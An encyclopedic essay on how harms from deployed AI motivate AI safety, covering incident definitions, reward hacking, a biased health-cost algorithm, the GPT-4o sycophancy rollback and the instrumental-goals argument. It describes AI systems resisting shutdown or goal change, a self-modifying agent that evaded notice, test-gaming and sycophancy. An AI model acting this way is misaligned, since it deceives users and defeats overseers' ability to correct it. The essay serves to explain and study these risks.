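# Unintended harms from deployed AI systems as a motivation for AI safety

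## What counts as an unintended harm, and how AI safety became a field

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It covers problems ranging from a chatbot misquoting a refund rule to the possible loss of human control over machines far more capable than today's. Accounts of why the field exists often start with cases like the chatbot. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, wrote that AI is moving into real-world use, where it often does unintended harm, and that this harm motivates a growing field of safety research. They also argued that "open-ended" AI, which keeps inventing new things without a fixed goal, has safety problems of its own.

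People dispute both halves of that claim, and some of the dispute comes from words that different writers use differently.

### Accidents, misuse and incidents

A deployed system is an AI system in real use, where its outputs or actions affect people or property. For example, a program that scores loan applicants is deployed once a bank starts to act on the scores, but not while it is only running on a researcher's laptop.

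*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard account of an accident, in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system built and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. In November 2022, for example, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada's employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which issued a small-claims ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. According to the AI Incident Database's *Air Canada* page, the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees for negligent misrepresentation.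 The case counts as an accident because the tribunal found carelessness rather than deceit.

The word "unexpected" in the 2016 definition is probably too strong. A company that releases a chatbot knowing it will get some answers wrong expects errors but doesn't intend them. It makes more sense to ask only whether the designers intended the harm.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster uses a language model to write convincing fake letters from a victim's bank. It can happen even when the system works perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science with input from more than 100 experts, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent as examples. The report separates "malicious use" from "malfunctions" and adds a group of "systemic risks" that fits neither heading well.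 For example, it finds some early evidence that people who rely on AI tools get worse at critical thinking, which would be a harm that nobody intended and no malfunction caused.

Unfair treatment is also hard to classify. A loan-scoring program may give one group of applicants unfairly low scores without anyone intending it, which is an unintended harm in the ordinary sense. Yet Amodei and his co-authors listed fairness, along with privacy, security and economic effects, among the problems they supported work on but would not discuss.

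An incident is an event recorded in a public database or an official report as one in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The Air Canada case, for example, is Incident 639 in the AI Incident Database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and adopted one that covers both actual harm and near misses. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, likewise include any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.

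The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a narrower definition. Its *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for events that led to actual harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". If Moffatt had avoided the loss by telephoning the airline before paying, the event would still be an incident under Atherton and McGregor's definition, but a hazard under the OECD's.

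These definitions cover misuse as well as accidents, so a rising incident count might reflect more fraud with no increase in malfunctions. The AI Incident Database also records allegations without judging whether they are true, as Atherton and McGregor stress. Its summary of the Air Canada case still describes the chatbot as "allegedly" giving wrong information, although a tribunal has decided the matter.

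### Specification, robustness and assurance

An engineer who knows that a harm was an accident still needs to know what to fix. For this, Ecoffet and colleagues used a division of safety problems that Ortega and Maini published in 2018 to set out the views of the safety team at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Each of these problems can occur without a bug in the usual sense. The program can run as written, and even score well by its own measure, but still fail to do what its designer wanted.

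Ecoffet and colleagues illustrated the division with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designer wants a clean floor but rewards the robot for collecting dirt, which is easier to measure. Collected dirt is then a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what the designer wants. The robot might discover that it can puncture its own bag, let the dirt fall out and pick it up again indefinitely, raising its score while the floor stays dirty. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a specification problem because the designer set the wrong goal. Better learning does not help and, if anything, would lead the robot to the trick sooner. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

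The robot could have a sensible goal and still break a vase because its training included no vases and it never learned that they are fragile. This is a robustness problem, in which the system fails under conditions that its training did not cover.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also describes a robot breaking a vase, but for a different reason. The robot is moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way because its reward depends only on the box. It might know that vases break, but its objective gives the vase no weight, so the fault is in the specification. The harm is the same in both examples, but showing the robot more vases in training would fix only the robot that did not recognise one. A report that "the robot broke a vase" is therefore not enough to tell which kind of safety research would have prevented the harm, and the same is true of many real incidents.

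Assurance problems concern whether the people in charge of a machine can understand and control it. With a robot vacuum, for example, they need to be able to work out why it keeps circling the same patch of carpet, and to switch it off easily without making things worse. A vacuum that is hard to understand or stop won't necessarily break anything as a result, but any other fault will last longer. These problems matter more when a system can do more on its own. Amodei and colleagues observed that a system that only makes recommendations to a person has fairly limited scope for harm, whereas one that controls an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct or oversee.

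### From fixed systems to open-ended ones

The vacuum cleaner in these examples is the same machine a year after its safety test as it was on the day of the test. Many AI systems also stay the same after testing. Training sets a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which the developer then freezes before releasing the system. The world around the system can still change, which is one source of robustness problems, but people are using the same system that the testers examined.

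A system that goes on learning loses this property to some degree. It adjusts its behaviour from experience in use, following a rule its designers chose, as when a robot vacuum learns the layout of its owner's flat. A developer can also update a system in steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "continual fine-tuning", in which the developer trains each new version on top of the last. Someone then at least has the chance to test each version before release.

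Self-modifying agents are further along. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as sending email or running code. A self-modifying agent changes its own memory, instructions, tools or code while in use. In the mildest form, it only keeps notes, which affect what it does later even though its parameters are frozen. The position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2026) relays a report of a stronger form, in which an agent running on software called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

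An open-ended system keeps producing new behaviour or products that an observer cannot predict but can learn from. Television static does not qualify because, although it is unpredictable, watching it teaches the viewer nothing. A machine that repeats a pattern does not qualify either, because an observer soon has nothing left to learn from it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) formally defines the idea in terms of an observer's prediction errors.

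Most machine learning uses what Ecoffet and colleagues call directed search, in which the designer writes down one objective and training adjusts the parameters to meet it. Open-ended search is instead usually modeled on biological evolution. In Tierra, an early computer version from 1991, the creator placed a hand-written, self-copying program in shared computer memory and let the copies evolve with no goal beyond survival and replication. Parasites evolved that lived off other programs, followed by hyperparasites that lived off the parasites, although nobody had written an objective specifying either.

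Sheth and her co-authors describe a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, which seems more accurate than separate categories because real products mix the features. An open-ended system can be built around a frozen language model, for example, with all the novelty coming from how the system feeds the model's earlier outputs back to it. But a continuum makes it less clear which systems a claim covers. Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and for brevity they use "open-ended AI" for a broader class of agents that includes partly adaptive ones. A warning about open-ended AI may therefore be about an assistant that keeps notes or about a system that produces novel outputs indefinitely, and evidence about the assistant may not be much use for judging the fully open-ended system.

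The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "open-ended domains" to mean settings with too many possible situations for a developer to test them all. The term describes the setting rather than the system, so a chatbot whose parameters never change still works in an open-ended domain if the public can type anything into it.

### A short chronology

Warnings about learning machines are older than the field. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that any independence we give such a machine is also a chance for it to defy us. Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "AI safety engineering" at a conference in 2011, along with a list of past AI failures. Much of the other writing before 2015 dealt with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such systems might threaten human existence. The standard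 example in this literature is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes over the planet's resources to make more of them.

In January 2015 more than 150 people, among them Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The attached research agenda covered topics from self-driving cars and autonomous weapons to the loss of control over superintelligent systems. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the letter, awarded $6.5 million in research grants.

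Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley followed in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They set out five practical research problems about accidents and preferred to discuss them without reference to superintelligence. Ortega and Maini published their division in 2018, and Ecoffet and colleagues published their paper in 2020.

Governments became more involved in 2023. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, and the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 the two countries agreed to develop tests for advanced models together. The first *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

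By late 2026 AI safety had official surveys and research agendas, as well as company policies. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) has a chapter on assessing risk, including the risk of losing control, and another on building trustworthy systems that begins with how to specify a system's purpose. The same summer the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The OECD's definition of an incident covers harm from the development of AI as well as its use, so a break-in by an agent still under test can count. In September Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper and by then head of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees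 to review new models, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Late that month representatives of 20 countries and the European Union, but not the United States or China, signed a non-binding declaration that AI should remain under human control.

The meaning of "AI safety" shifted over the same decade. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term as the popular name for reducing the risk of accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or misuse. That edition also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered.

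### Where the disagreements lie

Four views of what AI safety is for have developed from this history. The first is that safety research responds to the failures of real systems, and that practical work on accidents is the best preparation for more powerful AI. The second is that the field exists mainly to prevent harms that have not happened yet, including catastrophe for humanity. Critics, many of them from AI ethics (the study of discrimination, privacy and accountability in AI), object that this focus on the future neglects people whom AI systems have already hurt. A fourth group argues that open-ended AI needs its own safety work before anyone deploys it.

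Much of the dispute is about questions that evidence or careful argument can at least narrow. One is whether harms from deployed systems drove the field's growth, which publication counts can partly test. Another is whether anyone fixes the cause of an accident after it is recorded. It is also disputed whether the failures of today's systems predict worse failures in more capable ones or are a different kind of problem, and whether anyone can truthfully declare a system safe at deployment if its behaviour keeps changing afterwards.

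## The view that AI safety answers failures of real systems

The main attraction of treating AI safety as a response to real failures is that researchers can find what caused a harm, change one thing and measure whether the harm shrinks. They can't do that with a machine that doesn't exist yet. Holding this view doesn't require believing that only present harms matter. In its strongest version, the causes of small accidents are general, so removing them is also the best available preparation for larger accidents.

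Amodei and colleagues made this case in 2016, arguing that discussing accidents in terms of superintelligence could become speculative and imprecise. They preferred to start from the machine learning methods then in use, because researchers could begin experiments on those at once. They expected this work to help against both short-term and long-term risks. They also worried that even small accidents, in factories or hospitals for example, would justifiably make the public lose trust in automated systems.

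### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The 2016 paper uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. Two arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Another arises when the designer knows what a good result looks like but can't practically check for it often. The last two can occur even with a correct objective, because something goes wrong while the robot is learning or when it encounters conditions it never learned about.

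Negative side effects occur when an objective leaves things out, such as the vase in the box-moving robot's path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then have to think of the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else a robot can damage. Amodei and his co-authors therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment, but found it hard to write one. If the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its starting state, the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing works better, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) credits inverse reward design, a later method that treats the stated reward as incomplete, with avoiding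 side effects to some degree.

Reward hacking, as in the example of the vacuum cleaner with the punctured bag, also comes from a wrong objective. If the office robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces many such cases to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A designer who notices that the robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more might reward it for using bleach, and the robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. Recent AI agents have found comparable shortcuts in tests.

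Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly takes too long. A cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone for its owner. Nobody has time to ask everyone in the office about every object, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass that check by sweeping the dirt under a rug. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested giving the robot the result of the slow, accurate check on a small fraction of its attempts, so that it could learn which quick checks predict that result and when they stop doing so.

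A robot that learns by trial and error must try things whose results it cannot predict, which makes safe exploration a problem. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Designers can rule out the dangers they know about, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. But for a system that runs a power grid, the list of dangers to rule out would be far too long.

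Finally, distributional shift is the paper's name for the gap between training and use that causes robustness problems. A robot trained on factory floors might use chemicals that ruin an office, or wash the first pet it meets with soap. Learned systems are often just as confident when they are wrong, so the failure can go unnoticed. In a real case similar to the pet example, a robot vacuum in Florida drove over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house, according to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020). That paper treats the case as a side effect, though distributional shift seems the better description if the vacuum couldn't recognise what it had hit.

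Amodei and his co-authors considered the objection that all of these are mistakes by individual designers, who should have chosen better objectives. They replied that the same few causes, such as a robot's partial view of the room, turn up in very different systems and make a good objective hard to choose. If so, research on these causes would help many designers at once.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues from practical systems but contains few real accidents. It concedes that reward hacking might not occur in the fairly simple systems of 2016, or that developers might be able to correct it without much harm. One of its real examples is advertising software that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still. The damage in that case was some lost revenue. The argument from real failures was therefore partly a forecast in 2016. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel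 Dobbe later compared the paper's vocabulary with real cases and found it incomplete. Two later cases are well enough documented to show where the vocabulary fits.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick out the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

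The software did not use race as an input. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified for enrolment patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Cost is an imperfect measure of need. Sicker patients generally use more care, but an illness only adds to costs if it is treated, and Black patients got less treatment. Their care cost on average $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and his co-authors discuss several possible reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, software that predicts cost accurately will, on average, give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White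 patients. Among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

The software was designed to predict cost, and a check of how well it did so would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black and White patients went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995). The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

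In the study's best-known result, a simulation raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above that threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. This measures the size of the disparity, but no actual algorithm produced the 46.5% share.

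They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in the label, which is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict. The results below are for the patients that each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
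| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions required no new learning technique, and it nearly doubled the share of Black patients who would qualify automatically. The patients who qualified under the new label accounted for less of the total spending but more of the illness that the programme was meant to address.

Human review did much less. Doctors had the final say for many patients, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

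When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In a test on stored data, a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers were continuing to work with the company and aimed to put an improved version into use.

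The general diagnosis in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) fits this case well, because the objective was wrong and better learning would not have removed the disparity. The case is harder to call reward hacking, since the software found no trick, and cost was a poor measure of Black patients' needs before anyone optimised it. It also partly resembles the oversight problem, because insurance claims record everyone's costs while health has no single precise measure. Yet *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed fairness among the subjects it left to others, so this failure would probably have fallen outside its scope even though its analysis explains it.

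The case also led to more research, as the view predicts. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients the software selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses it to test a tool for detecting distorted labels, starting from only 1,024 patients. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that Congress asked a federal agency in 2020 to review health-care algorithms that use race and ethnicity, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the original study prompted the request.

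### A chatbot update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company had not intended. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

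OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

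A mild preference for agreement can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a standard model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer maximises reward while limiting how far the chatbot moves from its starting behaviour. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher reward. In the standard solution, if one answer earns $\Delta$ more reward than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Suppose a chatbot starts out endorsing a user's false belief 20% of the time and correcting it otherwise, and that endorsing it earns one extra point of reward. After training, the chatbot will endorse the belief about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and about 83% with $\beta = 3$. OpenAI's explanation is mainly about $\Delta$. The new signal raised the scores of agreeable answers relative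 to the rest, and ordinary training then made those answers more likely.

OpenAI didn't catch the problem in testing. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it decided to trust the users' reaction. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, so it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

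This resembles the hospital case, even though one system is a chatbot and the other is billing-based software. In both cases, people checked the system with a measure close to the one it was optimising. A cost predictor will look good when tested on cost, and a model trained partly on approval will look good when tested on whether users approve. The similarity is fairly good evidence that unrelated accidents share general causes.

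The evidence about GPT-4o is weaker in other respects. The explanation comes from the company responsible, which called it an early assessment and said only that the changes "may have played a part". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could have caused the flattery. If he was right, the reward signals may be only part of the cause. We also have no count of people harmed to compare with the hospital figures. In the user discussions that *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines, about 9.5% expressed serious concern, for example that the chatbot would validate harmful thoughts, while other users valued its warmth and some found it therapeutic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) offers more direct evidence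 of harm from sycophancy in general, from an experiment in which a model that echoed novices' beliefs misled them during problem-solving.

Correcting the objective was also harder than at the hospital, where people could agree that the programme was meant for the sick. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. But when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model had lost the personality they were attached to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts how Sam Altman then brought GPT-4o back for paying users. The restored model wasn't the withdrawn April version, but the episode shows that users disagree about how a chatbot should treat them.

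### The Safety Conception

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it intended. Most people would readily call that a safety problem. The health-care algorithm was also optimized for something other than what its users wanted, and it affected access to medical care, but researchers usually classify it as a fairness or ethics problem.

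In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should stop drawing this line. On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, as well as work on AI-enabled terrorism and machines that escape human control.

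They expect many safety researchers to agree with this when asked, but say that two habits conflict with it in practice. One is defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. For example, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* says that AI safety focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth of ability. Its next sentence calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a landmark of the field, although that paper deliberately discusses accidents without invoking such risks.

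The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to counting work as AI safety only if it uses these methods, because that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, as well as proposals for licensing AI developers. They don't object to borrowing the methods.

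Their explanatory argument is that a good definition should show why the field's typical projects belong together. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and a method for understanding how a model works is not specific to disasters of a particular size. A systematic review of 383 safety papers also found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems. Small and large harms can also have the same source. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained such things. A definition limited to catastrophe would include research on the bomb-making instructions but exclude research on the hate speech.

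The normative argument is about which definition would lead to less harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One funds and consults people purely according to how much harm their work is likely to prevent, one considers only future catastrophes, and one considers only engineering. The two restricted communities will automatically pass over some useful projects. Researchers in the catastrophe community must also argue that each experiment on a present model will carry over to future ones. If two teams ran much the same experiment, only the team willing to make that argument would count as doing safety work. AI companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation.

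The explanatory argument is the better of the two. The conclusion of the normative one is close to true by stipulation, since a community that always chooses the most effective projects will do at least as well as one that can't consider some of them. Real funders don't know in advance which projects are most effective, so a narrow field might protect neglected work on catastrophic risk from competition with more immediate and visible problems, much as a hospital might reserve money for rare diseases. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that under their definition, work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still get priority if it deserved it. They suspect it doesn't deserve priority over other work, but they don't offer an estimate, and the answer depends on how likely the catastrophes are.

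### Is this just responsible engineering?

A definition this wide might seem to cover almost everything a careful engineer does, which raises the question of what the word "safety" adds. Both cases above invite this objection, because the response in each resembles ordinary engineering. The hospital researchers changed a label, and OpenAI reviewed its release process. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) praised OpenAI's account by comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

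Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a related worry, that their definition is trivial, by listing research that it leaves out. Some scholars ask whether a government may legitimately use even a harmless algorithm to exercise power. Others want to secure justice for people whom a system has already wronged, or to build AI that improves people's lives. The definition does exclude this research, but these examples come from the ethics and politics of AI, so they don't address the case of an engineer who studies how to make a warehouse robot stop before it hits someone.

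The wording of the definition does exclude some work. It covers research projects, so a programmer who fixes a known bug in a bank's chatbot is not doing AI safety research. It also depends on a project's aim, so a study meant only to make a model cheaper to run doesn't count, even if it also makes the model safer. The warehouse study would still count if the robot uses AI, and that seems right. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sensibly says that some methods of ordinary software safety engineering apply to AI, but that developers can't rely on those methods alone. Ordinary testing assumes that someone can write down what the program should do. The hospital software and GPT-4o both did well on the measures their makers had chosen, but those were the wrong measures.

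The definition is broad but not empty. It is a poor guide to what to fund first, though, because it counts the warehouse robot and the end of civilisation equally as part of the field. And if AI safety is defined as research that aims to reduce harm from AI, then harm motivates it by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. The claim that unintended harms motivate AI safety can be tested only if it is about particular harms and particular research, for example, that accidents in deployed systems led people to publish work they would not otherwise have done.

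## The view that AI safety exists to prevent harms that have not happened yet

People worried about machines taking control decades before AI systems were used widely enough to hurt many people. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should "expect the machines to take control". Later that decade, the mathematician I. J. Good described how this might happen. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

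The first research groups started from the same idea. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) write in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and that the institute only later stopped trying to build it and turned to its dangers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. When Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for a book about global catastrophes, he said he could find no major works on the subject to cite. Oxford University Press published the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

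These founders were clearly motivated by concern about a future system. The thousands of people who joined the field later may not have had the same motive, but many prominent ones have said they share the concern. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement shows how far the concern had spread, but it doesn't estimate the risk or include the argument for it, which is in the earlier texts.

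### The argument from instrumental goals

Put together from those texts, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Whatever its final goal, a capable agent will usually have reason to acquire resources, keep itself running and stop people from changing the goal.
3. Designers don't know how to ensure that a very capable system has a goal that is safe for it to pursue.
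4. A system much more capable than people could act on these reasons despite their opposition, so the first serious failure may allow no second attempt.

If all four are true, people need to solve the problem before anyone builds such a system.

Bostrom (2012) calls the claim about intelligence and goals the "orthogonality thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will*. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use all of it to calculate the digits of pi.

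A natural objection is that a truly intelligent machine would see that this goal is pointless, or that hurting people is wrong. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, notes that he also answers critics by arguing that final goals could be stable and overwhelmingly strong.

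The thesis is only about what is possible, which isn't enough to show danger. Yudkowsky himself warned against inferring motive from ability, which he called the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". A superintelligent machine could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but we shouldn't expect one unless we have reason to think the machine would want to bake it. Concluding that such a machine will wipe out humanity because it could is the same mistake.

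Instrumental goals are supposed to supply the missing motive. The pi machine can calculate more digits of pi with more computers, fewer if someone reprograms it to work on the square root of two, and none if someone switches it off. So it has reason to acquire computers and to prevent reprogramming and shutdown, without any fear or malice. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and claimed that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word misleading, since people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without feeling any drive to do so.

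We can write the case of survival more exactly. Suppose that an agent chooses whatever makes its goal $G$ most likely. It then has a reason to keep running whenever

$$P(G \mid \text{running}) > P(G \mid \text{switched off}).$$

This is true of most goals that take time to achieve, including harmless ones such as curing a disease. It is false if the goal is to shut down, or if another system would finish the work just as well. The second exception matters for software, which can copy itself. Bostrom concluded that a software agent might care less about preserving a particular copy of itself than about preserving its goal.

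Giving the machine a modest goal doesn't obviously solve the problem. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it has a small reason to count again, and to acquire more resources for further checks. If checking has no downside for the agent and no other action would serve its goal better, it may never stop.

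Burden and colleagues use a result by Nate Soares and others to explain why it is also hard to reward a machine for accepting shutdown. If the reward is too small, the machine will resist shutdown, and if it is too large, the machine will try to make people press the shutdown button. Setting the reward equal to what the machine expects from carrying on normally can make it reckless. Suppose that both are 50 points, and that the machine can take a gamble that yields 100 points or nothing with equal probability. The gamble is normally worth 50 points, but if the machine can provoke a shutdown whenever it loses, the gamble is worth $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 50 = 75$ points.

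These examples all assume an agent that calculates how to get the most of something. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously behave this way. Bostrom also qualifies his claim about resources, noting that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get them or that competes with equally powerful agents. So the argument is strongest for a single system with a fixed goal and no serious rivals, which is very different from a chatbot.

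These texts should pay more attention to the claim that designers can't reliably choose a safe goal, since the rest of the argument depends on it. Bostrom says it is probably easier to build a machine that values only digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Some of the best evidence for the claim comes from the deployed systems that the rival view starts with. The makers of the hospital software chose the wrong goal, even though their task was easier than specifying human welfare.

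### Why waiting for harm would be a mistake

On this view, people could not learn from a serious enough failure of advanced AI as they do from airliner crashes, because they would no longer be alive or in control of the technology. After a crash, the investigators are still alive and in control of the rest of the fleet, so they can recover the wreckage and engineers can change the other aircraft.

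Yudkowsky argued that programmers can correct an AI system while they are more capable than it is. Once it overtakes them, they have to rely on whatever goal they have already given it, because a system with the wrong goal may resist correction, and would probably succeed. He imagined a machine trained to produce smiling human faces. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by pleasing them, and it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough, it can fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles.

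Bostrom described a similar change in a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will help people as long as this gets it more digits, and will destroy them if it ever expects to get more that way. Its good record in use is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it has other options. This is the main reason the absence of serious harm from deployed systems doesn't reassure people who accept the argument.

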